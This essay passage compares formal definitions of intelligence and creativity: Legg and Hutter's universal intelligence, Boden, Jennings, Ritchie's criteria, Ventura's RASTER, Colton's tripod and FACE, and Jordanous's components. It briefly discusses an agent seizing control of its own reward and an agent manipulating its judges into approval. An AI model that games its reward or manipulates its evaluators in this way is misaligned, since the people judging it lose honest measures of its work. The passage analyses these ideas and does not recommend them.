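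Favouring regular environments need not mean favouring short programs, however. The economists Dominitz and Manski write in *A Decision Theoretic Perspective on Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) that they know of no serious reason to believe simple environments are more likely than complex ones, and that people differ enormously in what they mean by "simple". This objection applies to AIXI because it uses the weights as its initial beliefs about the world. Where the weights are used only to score agents, one could answer that they are just a way to reward good reasoning.

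In practice, the bias may be milder than it looks from the formula, because there are far more long programs than short ones. A significant share of the environments that Legg and Veness sampled had programs of 20 symbols or more. Once programs reached 30 symbols, many of the environments looked incomprehensible to them.

### Skill without learning

François Chollet, then at Google, argued in *On the Measure of Intelligence* (2019) that developers can make a system skilled at any task by giving it enough built-in knowledge or training data, so a score based on skill doesn't show how well the system handles anything new. He instead defined intelligence as how efficiently a system acquires new skills, taking account of what it already knows and how much experience it gets.

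Agents that learn fast score higher on universal intelligence, since an agent that takes too long to understand an environment misses much of the reward. But the measure doesn't account for what the agent knew beforehand. Leike and Hutter show that a gigantic table of AIXI's responses for the early rounds can score almost as high as AIXI itself.

If an agent can succeed in a huge range of environments, Legg and Hutter don't care whether it uses a clever algorithm or an absurdly large table. They also give no extra credit for efficiency. If a rat could learn and solve problems as well as a person, they argue, nobody would call it more intelligent because its brain was smaller. They consider consciousness and creativity relevant only if these affect how well an agent performs.

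### What the formula achieved

Before 2007, people could argue about whether a chess computer was more intelligent than a simple learning program without agreeing on what the question meant. The formula gives the question an exact meaning once somebody has chosen a reference machine. It also made the objections exact, so Hibbard, Leike and Hutter could prove how much the choice of machine matters. Nobody could do that for a definition such as "the ability to carry on abstract thinking".

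Researchers still use the score, mainly as a way of thinking about intelligence. Genewein and colleagues at Google DeepMind, including Legg and Hutter, use it to describe intelligence as a continuous scale, with human-level AI in one region, superintelligence well above that, and AIXI at the upper end. They say they don't use the score literally, and they don't calculate it for any system. They also suggest that anyone who finds "all computable environments" too broad could give more weight to tasks that interest people, though this would require further assumptions about which tasks those are.

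Legg and Hutter had the environment supply the agent's rewards, though they were uneasy about this because rewards don't come from the universe itself. A person's pain on touching something hot, for example, arises inside the person. But if the agent controlled its own reward, it could give itself the maximum forever, which they compare to taking drugs. They considered a separate goal system that would judge the state of the environment and reward the agent, but left it out for simplicity.

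*Value Under Ignorance in Universal Artificial Intelligence* (2025) replaces the rewards AIXI receives with a utility function, which assigns a value to each possible history of the agent's actions and observations. The mathematics works for a wide range of such functions, but someone still has to choose one and so decide what counts as success.

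## Why is creativity harder to formalise than intelligence?

Legg and Hutter could define intelligence without saying which goals are worth pursuing, because in their scheme the rewards come from the environment. Nobody has found a similar way to define creativity without saying what makes a poem good. Velarde (2019), in *Artificial Intelligence and Its Impact on the Fourth Industrial Revolution*, cites the psychologist Richard Haier for the view that creativity is harder than intelligence to define and evaluate.

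A definition is formal if people who accept it and agree on the facts must reach the same verdict, even if they cannot calculate it. Universal intelligence is formal in this sense once somebody has chosen a reference machine, although no computer can work out the exact score, so it would be unfair to reject a definition of creativity for being incomputable. A formal definition also need not match every everyday use of a word. In physics, someone who holds a heavy suitcase still for an hour does no work on it, and physicists keep that definition even though it conflicts with everyday use.

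### Who decides what is good?

The main argument that creativity is harder to formalise than intelligence is that original work can change the standards used to judge it. The rules of chess determine who has won, so a chess program can learn from an undisputed reward. No such rules determine how good a sonata is, and if it is original enough, listeners may need new standards before they can judge it.

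Wiggins gave the standards for judging value a symbol, E, but did not say what they contain. He called value fundamentally important, yet wrote that it "can safely be left for another time". This did not weaken his description of search, but it left out what Boden considered the hardest part.

In *Creativity and artificial intelligence* (1998), Boden predicted that AI researchers would find it easier to model how new ideas arise than to automate their evaluation. One of her examples was AM, a program from the 1970s that proposed mathematical concepts. Its programmer gave it rules of thumb for what makes a concept interesting, but AM still produced far more useless concepts than powerful ones, and its ratings were often wrong by human standards.

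The joke program Jape did better, partly because it had a much narrower task. It filled in nine sentence patterns to make riddles such as "What do you call a depressed train? A low-comotive." Its developer, Kim Binsted, found that children generally preferred jokes from published joke books, but the difference disappeared when she left out the riddles from Jape's weakest patterns. Joke-book writers also leave out their weaker jokes, so part of the books' advantage came from selection.

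A programmer can sometimes avoid the problem by describing a style so well that everything in it is good. Boden mentions a set of rules for the Prairie houses of the American architect Frank Lloyd Wright, which generates every Prairie house he designed and others he didn't. Experts recognise them all as belonging to the style. But once a program changes the rules, the new houses must be judged at least partly by new standards. People already struggle to say what they like about a Bach fugue, and Boden thought it even harder to say what they like about an unfamiliar kind of music.

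She saw no reason in principle why a program could not judge its own ideas well enough to transform a style fruitfully, but she thought programmers would first have to express the relevant values clearly enough to implement them. Learned models have largely removed that requirement. Developers can train a model on people's ratings to predict what they will like without anybody writing the standard down, much as Coconet learned harmony. This weakens the argument from value, because a program can copy a standard that nobody can state.

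A model trained on human ratings learns the raters' taste at the time they gave the ratings. Boden pointed out that even Bach, Mozart and Donne went through periods of neglect or criticism. A model trained on ratings from one of those periods would have given their work lower scores.

### Programs that change their own standards

In *Developing Creativity*, Jennings (2008) sets three conditions for *creative autonomy*, a program's ability to move beyond the standards it started with. The program must be able to judge a work without asking anybody at the time. It must change its standards without being told when or how. Its judgements and changes must also not be purely random, because a program that chose at random could otherwise meet the first two conditions.

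Jennings assumes that society constructs value, so different critics have different standards. Wiggins used a single set of standards, E, but Jennings gives each creator a separate set for every critic it knows. *E*ᵢⱼ is what creator *i* knows about the taste of critic *j*, and *E*ᵢᵢ is the creator's own standards, which start out empty. A beginner therefore has to judge its work by combining what it knows of other critics' tastes, giving more weight to the critics it likes best.

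Suppose a program expects critics A, B and C to rate one of its poems 0.8, 0.6 and 0.1, and gives the critics weights of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2. Jennings leaves the exact rule open, but a weighted average would be 0.40 + 0.18 + 0.02 = 0.60. At this stage, the program's score only combines the opinions it expects from others.

Jennings then adds a mechanism modelled on pride. The program stores its successes and is designed to avoid a sharp fall in their average rating. If critic A turns against poems of this kind and would now give this one 0.2, the blend drops to 0.30. The program must represent A's new taste accurately, so it keeps the poem's rating up by adding to *E*ᵢᵢ a standard of its own that it did not copy from any critic.

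The program might also acquire standards by explaining its judgements. If a critic asks why it rated a poem highly, it may give reasons that only roughly fit how it reached the judgement, and then adopt those reasons as rules. A single critic could exploit this by asking until the program produced a rule the critic liked. Jennings therefore thought that a program needs many critics to become autonomous, and that isolating it from people would be a mistake. Jennings had not built such a program, and offered the idea as something to test.

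The scheme answers part of the argument from value, because it describes exactly how standards can change in response to events. But it gives no reason to expect the changes to be improvements. The same notation would describe a program that invents a rule so that it can keep rating its old poem highly and a program that has detected a real merit the critic missed. Jennings's program would have criteria of its own, which Cohen thought AARON lacked, but there might be no good reason for them.

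### Checked proofs and open-ended research

If evaluation is what makes creativity difficult, AI should do best where a computer can check the results. Much of what happened in 2026 fits this. On 20 November, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at the AI company Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis that he had found with its language model Claude. The 1859 hypothesis concerns where a certain function equals zero, and through those points the distribution of the prime numbers. The proof is 17 million lines of Lean, a language in which a computer can check every step. Williams (2026), in *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem*, thinks this is probably more Lean code than people have ever written.

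A day later, the Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) certified that the proof was correct, after four checks. The code compiled without errors, and the theorem it proved was exactly the one in Mathlib, Lean's library of mathematics. Several independent programs accepted the proof, and the statement in Mathlib matched what mathematicians mean by the Riemann hypothesis. Computers could do most of this, but the last check relied on experts who had studied the statement.

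The proof is new and valuable, and a mathematician working with a program found it, so it is hard to argue that creative work is beyond formal methods. But the Lean checkers tested only whether the proof was correct, and they would also accept a proof of something trivial. It was valuable because mathematicians had wanted it for 167 years. Claude therefore had a goal whose worth nobody disputed, as an agent does in Legg and Hutter's scheme.

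Mathematicians also want a proof to explain why a theorem is true, but Lean has no test for how much a proof explains. Alpöge's attempt at a written version ran to more than 250,000 pages, and Romero (2026) reports in *AI Just Cracked the Hardest Problem in Mathematics. It Will Change Everything* that he called it an "unreadable travesty of slop". The computer scientist Scott Aaronson expected mathematicians to spend years distilling the ideas, according to Torres (2026) in *A claimed proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, checked in Lean*.

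Torres also reports that Alpöge worked with Claude on the proof for months, whereas most of the 377 results that OpenAI released in October came from a single prompt each. An expert who guides a search for months may be judging which ideas are promising, but the OpenAI results suggest that programs can often succeed without that help when the goal is clear.

Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026), in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, see a "growing chasm" between AI's performance on tasks with easily verified results and its performance on open-ended ones. They point to an experiment in which Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (*Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, 2026) gave AI agents the research questions from two unpublished machine-learning papers. For each question, an agent had six days, $3,000 to spend on using AI models, and extra computing power for experiments. The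 researchers who wrote the original papers then graded the results as they would a conference submission.

The agents did all the engineering without help, but both of their papers received clear rejections, with overall marks of 2 and 1 out of 6. The papers scored 3 and 2 out of 4 for originality, and neither scored higher on quality, clarity or significance. This fits Boden's prediction, since the agents found it easier to produce something new than something good.

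However, the agents sent their drafts to AI reviewers, which spotted many of the faults that the human graders later found. The agents' own review process never recommended acceptance in dozens of rounds. The agents mostly responded by adding caveats and did not redesign the study. Evaluation worked better than generation, the reverse of what Boden expected. This is weak evidence against her, because finding faults in a poor experiment is easier than recognising a good idea that looks strange, and a reviewer that rejected everything would also have been right about both papers.

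The experiment was also small. The graders knew that an AI had written the papers, and they had already answered the same questions in their own way. Some failures, such as ignoring length limits and leaving more than half the money unspent, had little to do with creativity. A second model made nearly all the same mistakes when Kirgis and colleagues repeated one of the tests, so the results probably don't reflect a quirk of one system. But a single round of grading can show that a gap exists without showing that it is growing.

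Todd (2026), in *"Unverifiable" tasks won't stop AI progress*, argues that AI is only a couple of years behind on tasks that are hard to check. He cites a test by Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, in which experts and models score the same set of more than a thousand arguments about philosophy, decision theory and AI safety. The models have improved steadily, and if the trend continues, they will match the experts in the first half of 2028. Todd accepts that research taste and creative writing may be improving more slowly than other skills.

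This dispute is about how fast AI is improving, not whether creativity can have a formula. Language models have become much better at writing stories although nobody can define a good story, because developers could use people's judgements instead. Checkable tasks can also require creativity, and open-ended ones can require intelligence. Proving an old conjecture is checkable but can take great creativity, while planning a research project is open-ended and takes intelligence. The evidence from 2026 therefore supports a limited version of the argument from value, which is that progress is much easier when results can be checked easily and reliably, and works of art rarely can be.

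### A score that changes overnight

A highly original melody can stop being original, without any change to its notes, if another composer publishes the same melody first. A person does not become less intelligent when someone else turns out to be equally clever. This difference looks like another reason why creativity might be harder to formalise than intelligence.

Many quantities depend on circumstances and can still be defined exactly. A stone weighs less on the Moon, for example, and the formula for weight includes the strength of gravity. Wiggins similarly defines novelty relative to the context in which the creator works. He also divides each conceptual space into the concepts that creators have discovered and those they haven't.

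Novelty can be defined exactly with a variant of Kolmogorov complexity. Let K(*x* | *H*) be the length of the shortest program that produces the artefact *x* when the program can consult *H*, a record of everything made before. An exact copy of a Bach chorale has very low complexity, because the program only has to point to the right item in the record. A copy with one wrong note has slightly more. If the chorale has 200 notes and each could change to any of eleven other pitches, there are 2,200 possible changes, and specifying one takes about 11 bits. A completely new chorale would usually take far more. This makes novelty a matter of degree, so a chorale with one wrong note counts as less novel than the first piece of twelve-tone music.

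The measure gives random notes a very high score, so it works only as a measure of novelty. Nobody could calculate it exactly, but universal intelligence isn't computable either. Any record of everything ever made would also be incomplete, though that would only make the score uncertain.

Intelligence tests also depend on history. A puzzle stops testing a person's intelligence once she has learned the answer, and Chollet criticised scores based on skill because they don't account for what a system already knew. But an intelligence test depends only on the history of the person or system being tested, whereas H-creativity depends on everybody's work, including works that no longer exist. Judging creativity therefore requires much more information than judging intelligence, though the difference is one of degree.

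### Work that breaks the rules

A formal definition has to describe the possible works in advance, yet some of the most admired artists did things that nobody had allowed for. A formula that covered only music in major and minor keys would have excluded Schönberg's twelve-tone pieces. Wiggins addressed this by putting each style inside a larger universe of possible works and letting a creator search over sets of rules.

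In *Can Machines Design?*, Hein and Condat combined this idea with a theory of general intelligence. They started from the Gödel machine, Schmidhuber's design for a program that can rewrite its own code. One part of the program works on its task while another looks for a mathematical proof that some change to the code would increase the program's expected reward. If it finds a proof, it makes the change. In Hein and Condat's version, the first part explores a conceptual space using Wiggins's rules. The second part can change those rules, the search technique and even how the program calculates its reward. A fixed program can therefore describe a creator that changes the rules of its own style.

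Hein and Condat only sketched this machine, and the need for a proof would lead it to accept few changes. Picasso, for example, could hardly have proved that people would come to admire Cubism. The machine can also rewrite its test for accepting changes, but each rewrite has to pass the current test. The objection about rules therefore leads back to the problem of value.

A formal description can also leave out the feature that an artist changes. In a universe that contains only images, a urinal in a plumber's shop and the same urinal in an art gallery are a single point, so the description misses Duchamp's creative act, which was to move the urinal from one setting to the other. Wiggins avoids this problem by assuming that his universe can represent anything, much as Legg and Hutter include every computable environment. The problem seriously limits particular programs, though not definitions,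 because a programmer has to choose a smaller universe, such as all grids of coloured pixels, and an artist can always work outside it.

### One word for many things

The philosopher Ludwig Wittgenstein pointed out that board games, card games and ball games have no single feature in common. They resemble each other as members of a family do, where two cousins may share a nose and two others a way of walking. If creativity is also a *family resemblance* concept, a formula may capture one kind of creativity and miss the rest.

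In *Why a Formal Definition of Computational Creativity Might be Elusive*, presented at a workshop of the 2026 ICCC, Guerzhoy assumes that a program is creative if human judges consider it creative, and asks whether anyone could derive a formal definition from their verdicts. He thinks the judges would need to consider the program together with the data it has seen, because a single artefact is not enough to judge by. A program that produced the same beautiful poem every time, for example, would not be creative.

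Guerzhoy suggests that a creative program usually relies on a lot of past data and an intricate process that is neither a simple recipe nor pure chance. He also thinks there are several ways to be creative that have little or nothing to do with one another. A researcher looking for what creative programs have in common might therefore have to compare many complicated programs, each with its own huge store of data.

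Guerzhoy compares creative programs to SAT solvers, which look for a way to make a logical formula true. For example, "(A or B) and (not A or B) and (not B or C)" is true whenever B and C are both true. A formula with 100 variables has more than 10³⁰ possible combinations of true and false, but good solvers can often handle much larger formulas. Computer scientists have no formal theory of what makes a solver good, partly because each solver suits some kinds of formula and not others, and partly because the methods are intricate. Guerzhoy argues that if some SAT solvers count as creative, defining computational creativity is at least as hard as finding that theory.

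The comparison with SAT solvers seems to confuse defining something with explaining it. A good SAT solver is fairly easy to define as one that quickly solves most of the formulas people care about, but researchers lack an explanation of how the good ones do it. Someone who defined creativity by its results would likewise not need to know how creative programs work. Guerzhoy's argument is stronger against definitions based on process, and researchers disagree about whether process should count.

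Guerzhoy also notes that no general method can tell whether two programs always behave in the same way. This too limits tests rather than definitions. "This program will eventually stop" has an exact meaning, although no general method can determine, for every program, whether it is true. He says his argument doesn't depend on the strange cases that make such questions unanswerable in general, because he expects ordinary creative programs to be hard to compare as well.

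Intelligence may also be a family resemblance concept. Legg and Hutter began with about 70 definitions, picked out some common themes and dropped the rest. Guerzhoy thinks his argument is weaker for mental abilities with clearly defined outputs, which is a fair reason to expect creativity to be harder to formalise. Wiggins considered "creativity" a more overloaded word than "intelligence". "That's a creative painting" could mean that the painting is new and good, or that the painting itself creates things. He decided to avoid the word as far as he could and use "novelty" and "value" instead.

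People find it harder to agree on a definition when a word has many meanings, but they can still define one of those meanings exactly, as Dorin and Korb did when they left out value. Guerzhoy does not say that a formal definition is impossible. He calls his scenario "somewhat plausible" and accepts that the creative programs may be distributed in a way that makes the barriers possible to overcome.

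### Is creativity part of intelligence?

Guerzhoy says that his argument applies to general intelligence only to the extent that intelligence includes creativity. According to Hein and Condat, Hutter treats creativity as a corollary of general intelligence, so a generally intelligent system is necessarily creative. If Hutter is right, creativity might not need its own formula.

This is plausible because some of the computable environments in the intelligence formula reward an agent only for things that are both new and good. One might reward each good melody only the first time it appears, so an agent that does well in every environment has to be able to produce new melodies. Boden would have agreed with part of this, since she traced creativity to ordinary abilities, such as noticing analogies, searching for solutions and criticising one's own ideas, rather than to a special faculty. But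 she also thought that it involved motivation and emotion, and depended on culture and personality.

Hutter's view is less convincing for imperfect agents. A world with novelists, readers and critics would take far more than 30 bits to describe, so writing dreadful novels there would lower an agent's universal intelligence score by less than a billionth of a point. An agent could therefore score highly with no talent for anything that people usually call creative. AARON, by contrast, would have a tiny score because it could do nothing but draw, even though galleries around the world showed its drawings.

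Creativity does have formal definitions. Schmidhuber's compression progress and Dorin and Korb's definition are both fairly exact once somebody has specified an observer or a set of existing frameworks, but they give odd results in easy cases, such as the bus timetable and the sonnets full of turnips. Universal intelligence gives a sensible result for Deep Blue, but with a badly chosen reference machine it can give a very high score to an agent that does nothing. The intelligence formula therefore works better in easy cases, but it is also far from a finished definition.

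### Averaging over tastes

Legg and Hutter's definition of intelligence avoids choosing between goals by averaging an agent's performance over all of them. A similar definition should work for a poet, who can adapt to each goal, but it doesn't work for a single poem, because a finished poem is fixed.

Suppose judges score poems from −1 to 1, and every possible judge is paired with another who has exactly the opposite taste and the same weight. Legg and Veness did much the same when they reversed the rewards in half of their test environments. A poem that gets 0.8 from one judge gets −0.8 from the opposite judge, so every poem, from a limerick to *Paradise Lost*, has an average score of 0.

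A poet who sees the scores can do better. If her first poem gets 0.8, she writes another like it. If it gets −0.8, she writes the opposite kind of poem, which gets 0.8. Her two poems get 0.8 and 0.8 from the first judge, and −0.8 and 0.8 from the second, an average of 0.4. She gets this higher average by learning what a judge wants, which is close to what Legg and Hutter mean by intelligence. This supports Hutter's view as far as creators are concerned. But people who call *Hamlet* creative don't mean that Shakespeare could have pleased an audience with the opposite taste.

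Scoring the work itself requires choosing an audience. The audience and the history of earlier works can both be inputs to the formula, as the reference machine already is for intelligence. If these were the only differences, creativity would be harder to formalise only because it needs more inputs.

Critics of the intelligence formula consider it a defect that the choice of machine can matter so much. The choice of audience has a different effect, because in art, taste is often what people disagree about. If one art critic thinks a painting is creative and another thinks it is worthless, a formula that takes each critic's taste as an input will only reproduce their opinions. The intelligence formula can at least rank a simple learning program above Deep Blue, whatever Deep Blue's admirers think.

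The mathematics of Legg and Hutter's scheme can handle works that change people's taste. The reward in an environment can depend on everything that has happened there so far, so an environment could include a public that dislikes the first ten Cubist paintings and loves the eleventh. But the reward could be the same whether the public had learned to see something in the paintings or a clever advertising campaign had worn down its resistance. This difference matters little for intelligence, since an agent that manipulates its judges has still achieved its goal, but few people would call a painting creative just because its maker had tricked them into admiring it.

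Boden thought that the ultimate vindication of creative AI would be a program that persuaded people its ideas were valuable after those ideas had at first puzzled or even repelled them. Whether a formula could capture this depends on what makes the ideas valuable. If value is whatever an audience comes to accept, as Jennings assumes, then a measure of creativity needs a history, an audience and a description of how tastes change, and it differs from a measure of intelligence only in degree. If a whole audience can be mistaken about value, the measure also needs a theory of what is really good. It would then differ in kind from a measure of intelligence, because Legg and Hutter could define intelligence without such a theory.

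## How do researchers decide whether a program is creative?

Theorists haven't agreed on a formula for creativity, but someone who writes a poetry program still needs to know whether a new version is more creative than the last, and needs evidence that will persuade people who didn't build it. Since about 2000, researchers have proposed several procedures for judging this. All of them leave some decisions to the evaluator, such as what counts as good or which abilities matter, and most of their failures come from those decisions.

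### Ritchie's criteria

Ritchie thought that people could not investigate whether computers can be creative until they could decide whether a particular program had behaved creatively on a particular occasion. *Some Empirical Criteria for Attributing Creativity to a Computer Program* (Ritchie, 2007) offers 18 criteria for deciding this.

Judges rate each output from 0 to 1 on *typicality*, which is how clearly it is an example of its kind, and on *value*, which is how good it is. For example, the judges who tested the joke program Jape said whether each item was a joke and how funny it was. Critics rarely need to ask whether a human poet's work is a poem, but many programs of the time failed to produce recognizable examples of their kind.

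Ritchie did not ask the judges to rate novelty. He inferred it partly from low typicality, which suggests a departure from the norms of the genre, and partly by comparing the outputs with the program's inspiring set, the works that guided its making. If R is the set of outputs and I is the inspiring set, three of his criteria are:

- Criterion 1: AV(typ, R) > θ. The average typicality of the outputs is above a threshold, θ.
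- Criterion 7: ratio(Vᵧ,₁(R) ∩ T₀,ᵦ(R), T₀,ᵦ(R)) > θ. A large enough share of the atypical outputs is good.
- Criterion 10a: 1 − ratio(I ∩ R, R) > θ. A large enough share of the outputs is not in the inspiring set.

Here T₀,ᵦ(R) is the set of outputs with typicality at most β, and Vᵧ,₁(R) is the set of outputs with value at least γ. The symbol ∩ means the members that two sets share, and "ratio" means the size of the first set divided by the size of the second.

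Suppose a program writes ten melodies, and the evaluator sets β at 0.5, γ at 0.6 and θ at 0.5. Four of the melodies are atypical:

| Melody | Typicality | Value |
|---|---|---|
| A | 0.20 | 0.8 |
| B | 0.30 | 0.4 |
| C | 0.40 | 0.7 |
| D | 0.45 | 0.9 |

Three of the four atypical melodies (A, C and D) are good, so the ratio in criterion 7 is 0.75 and the program passes. Criterion 6 divides the same three melodies by all ten outputs, which gives 0.3, so the program fails. Both results are reasonable, because the program produces few atypical melodies but most of them are good. The choice of threshold is harder to defend. If the evaluator lowers β to 0.35, only A and B count as atypical, the ratio in criterion 7 falls to 0.5, and the program no longer passes.

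When Pablo Gervás applied Ritchie's criteria to WASP, his program for writing Spanish verse, the results depended on the thresholds he chose. Volunteers had rated 168 of the program's stanzas. With all the thresholds at 0.7, 12 per cent of the atypical stanzas counted as good. Lowering the threshold for value to 0.3 raised the figure to 45 per cent, and setting all the thresholds at 0.5 reduced it to zero. Ritchie suggests basing the thresholds on how judges rate works by people, which at least gives a reason for choosing one number over another.

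Evaluators can also change what the ratings mean. Divago, a program that blends concepts such as "horse" and "bird", had no human judges. Its developers measured typicality by how close a blend was to the concepts already stored in the program, and value by how well it met the goal they had set. The program's imaginary creatures got a perfect average score for value. Ritchie objected that researchers who did this kept his formulas but measured something else. He also thought they read too much into the results. For example, two researchers concluded that a program could produce creative melodies after finding one piece in 21 that was atypical but good.

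Checking whether a program's output already appears in its inspiring set, the existing works used to build it, is a crude test of novelty, because a sonnet that differs from an existing one by a single word counts as completely new. Ritchie proposed treating anything within a certain distance of a known work as a copy, which requires a way to measure the distance between poems.

Colton, Pease and Ritchie had earlier suggested a way to detect programs tuned to reproduce known works. The evaluator removes one piece of the program's knowledge and checks which good outputs disappear. If removing a rule eliminates five good outputs, four from the inspiring set and one new, the ratio of old to new is 4. A ratio above 1 means that the rule contributes more to recreating old works than to producing new ones.

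Ritchie expected evaluators to choose the criteria that fit their idea of creativity. A program can't do well on all of them, because some reward typical outputs and others reward atypical ones. But most researchers who used the criteria calculated all 14 in his original list.

### A program designed to pass

*A Reductio Ad Absurdum Experiment in Sufficiency for Evaluating (Computational) Creative Systems* describes RASTER, a ridiculous program that Ventura invented in 2008 to see whether criteria for creativity would reject it. RASTER fills a grid of 450 by 350 pixels with black and white at random. It then picks a random picture from the web, converts it to black and white and compares the two. If they nearly match, it presents its own grid as a finished work, and if not, it starts again. There are 2¹⁵⁷⁵⁰⁰ possible grids, a number with more than 47,000 digits, so RASTER could only be a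 thought experiment.

Ventura measured both typicality and value by how recognisable the image is, and gave RASTER no inspiring set. That made 15 of the 18 criteria redundant, undefined or automatically zero. The other three test whether the average value is high, whether most outputs are good and whether the program avoids copying its inspiring set. RASTER passed all three, however high the thresholds.

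Ventura then imagined iRASTER, which starts from a set of example images and mixes and alters them. It met six of the seven criteria that applied to it. Ventura was sure that RASTER is not creative but less sure about iRASTER. He suggested counting how many of the criteria a program meets and adding one for efficiency, measured as the share of its works that it finishes rather than discards. A poet who keeps 5 of 20 drafts would score 0.25, and RASTER would score almost zero. But a careful poet would also score lower than one who publishes everything. A reviewer of Ventura's paper proposed holding works that take longer to a higher standard.

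The experiment is weaker evidence against Ritchie's criteria than it first appears. *Creativity vs quality* (Jordanous, 2018) objects that Ventura tested only whether the images were recognisable, and a recognisable picture of a car park may be dull. Because this one rating stood for both typicality and quality, no image could be both atypical and good. RASTER therefore scored zero on the criteria based on such works, and Ventura set those criteria aside. Ritchie advises evaluators to choose which criteria to use, and one who did so would probably have kept at least one of these.

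RASTER exposes a weakness in how the criteria treat novelty. Its images nearly match pictures already on the web, but they count as new because Ventura left the web out of the inspiring set. He reasoned that the web pictures don't guide the search, which is a fair reading of Ritchie. A program can therefore pass the novelty test by producing near-copies of works its maker never used.

### Does it matter how a work was made?

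Ritchie ignores how a program works when judging its creativity, and he admits that this may be his most contentious assumption. People usually judge artists by their works because they can't observe the artist's mind, and he wants programs judged the same way. He also wants to find out which kinds of program produce creative results. If evaluators counted a program as creative because it changes the rules of a style, they could not discover whether changing the rules leads to creativity. When somebody knows the method behind a work, Ritchie would judge the method as an artefact too, by how new and good it is compared with other methods.

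In *Creativity Versus the Perception of Creativity in Computational Systems*, Colton (2008) argues from experience with his own programs against judging a program by its outputs alone. That approach had worked well for HR, his mathematics program, but badly for The Painting Fool, because people who look at paintings care about how the painter made them.

Colton imagines an exhibition with two paintings of apparently random dots. One artist explains that each dot stands for a friend, with its colour showing the artist's feelings and its position showing how close they are. The other says the dots are random. A visitor decides to buy the painting about friendship, but when he returns, neither artist is there and he can't tell which painting it is. A companion points out that the two look alike, so he could buy either. He buys neither, which Colton thinks is reasonable.

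Ritchie could reply that the artist with the friends made two things, a picture and a code that links dots to people, and that the code is the original part. Colton accepts this description, so they disagree less than they seem to. But a judge who sees only the paintings would miss the code. Ritchie's own method also needs more than the outputs, because judges would give high marks to a program that prints sonnets stored in its memory, and an evaluator could detect this only by knowing what its maker had put there.

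Information about process can also mislead people. If the other artist had lied and told the story about friendship, the visitor would have been just as moved. The same concern applies to Colton's newspaper poetry program, which explained itself with sentences from a template.

An evaluator who looks only at the process can also miss that the results are getting worse. In an abstract in ICCC's *Accepted Papers* (2025), Steven Rick and colleagues describe measuring the range of meanings people cover while looking for ideas. People who saw a more varied set of ideas chose more varied ones and were more satisfied with them, but other people judged the chosen ideas less innovative, inspiring and enjoyable.

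### Skill, appreciation and imagination

Colton proposed that software should count as creative only if people can see skill, appreciation and imagination in how it behaves. A painter without skill would never produce anything, one without appreciation would never produce anything of value, and one without imagination would at best produce pastiche. He calls these qualities the creative tripod because all three are needed.

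By Colton's standard of skill, imagination and appreciation, AARON was skilful and imaginative but not creative, because it could not judge the value of its own pictures. He did call HR creative, since it measures how interesting its concepts are and changes its search accordingly. He said the same of a program by John Collomosse and Peter Hall that turns photographs into Cubist-style pictures. He counted it as appreciative because it detects the important features of its subject. Detecting a subject's features is different from judging a finished picture, so Colton applied a stricter test to AARON than to the Cubist program. In 2008 he did not yet call The Painting Fool creative, since it had shown the three qualities only at different times.

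Ventura argued that even RASTER has all three qualities. It searches at random, which he counted as imagination; compares the results with real pictures, which he counted as appreciation; and presents only images that pass, which he counted as skill. People would probably not see these qualities in RASTER if they knew how it worked, but Colton gives no rule for settling such a disagreement.

Developers can also influence what people see. Colton wrote The Painting Fool's website in the program's own voice and let visitors watch it add each stroke. He reports anecdotal evidence that people valued the paintings more when they had watched. He wanted to break a vicious circle in which people assume that software can't be creative, think less of its pictures, and then take the poor pictures as proof. This aim is reasonable, but the same presentation would also help a program that couldn't judge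 its own work. Ventura asked whether self-promotion might then be enough to make something creative.

### FACE and the curation coefficient

In 2011 Colton, John Charnley and Alison Pease proposed FACE, a way of recording which parts of the creative work a program does. The letters stand for framing, aesthetic, concept and expression of a concept. In Colton's skyline project, a finished skyline is an expression, the procedure for arranging rectangles is a concept, and the scoring formula is an aesthetic. A commentary on the picture would be framing. For each of the four, a program can produce either an example or a method for making more, so there are eight kinds of creative act.

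The FACE model records which kinds of creative act a program performs, so an evaluator can see whether a new version does more than the old one. In the skyline project, the program HR took over the aesthetic act from Colton by inventing the measures used to judge the images. Colton and Wiggins's definition of the field also emphasizes the responsibilities a program takes on. But FACE doesn't record how well the program performs each act. Colton's newspaper poetry system was called "Full-FACE" because it performed all four kinds, although it chose its aesthetic from only ten possibilities.

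The curation coefficient is simpler, since it is just the fraction of a program's output that its author would show. Colton and his colleagues published three of 41 newspaper poems. If those were the only ones they would have shown, the coefficient would be 3/41, or about 0.07. Without this figure, a reader who sees three good poems can't know how many bad ones the authors threw away.

The curation coefficient depends on the author's standards, and authors have a reason to be generous about their own programs. It also favors programs that attempt little. Kirnberger's dice game would score almost 1, since every throw gives an acceptable minuet, and so would a program that printed the same good poem every time. A program that attempted something harder might deserve more credit but score lower. Hiller and Isaacson's method of publishing an impartial sample avoids the author's judgement, but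 leaves readers to sort the good work from the bad.

### Jordanous's procedure

In 2012 Jordanous proposed a procedure in which evaluators state what they mean by creativity before they test for it. To help them, she and Bill Keller studied the words researchers use to write about creativity. In *Modelling Creativity* (2016), they describe comparing 30 influential papers on the subject, published between 1950 and 2009 in psychology, computing and other fields, with 60 papers on other subjects, matched by field and year.

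They then looked for words that turned up unexpectedly often in the papers on creativity. The creativity papers contained about 300,000 words and the others about 700,000, so a word with no special connection to creativity should appear in the creativity papers about 30 per cent of the time. Suppose a word occurs 50 times in all, 40 of them in the creativity papers, where 15 would be expected. Its score is

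40 × ln(40/15) + 10 × ln(10/35) ≈ 26.7

where ln is the natural logarithm. Jordanous and Keller kept words that scored at least 10.83 and occurred more often than expected in the creativity papers. After removing rare words and errors, they had 694, with "thinking", "process" and "innovation" at the top.

Software grouped words that people use in similar ways. "Concept" and "idea", for instance, can both follow "applied the". Jordanous and Keller then examined the groups by hand and arrived at 14 components of creativity:

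- active involvement and persistence
- dealing with uncertainty
- domain competence
- general intellectual ability
- generation of results
- independence and freedom
- intention and emotional involvement
- originality
- progression and development
- social interaction and communication
- spontaneity and subconscious processing
- thinking and evaluation
- value
- variety, divergence and experimentation

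A program need not have all 14 components of creativity. Some conflict, such as independence and social interaction, and their importance differs between fields. The evaluator therefore decides which components matter for the kind of work being evaluated, turns them into standards, and tests the program against each one. When Jordanous did this for three programs that improvise music, the most important components were social interaction, emotional involvement and musical competence. The programs also had the most to gain from improving in these areas, which a single creativity score would not have shown.

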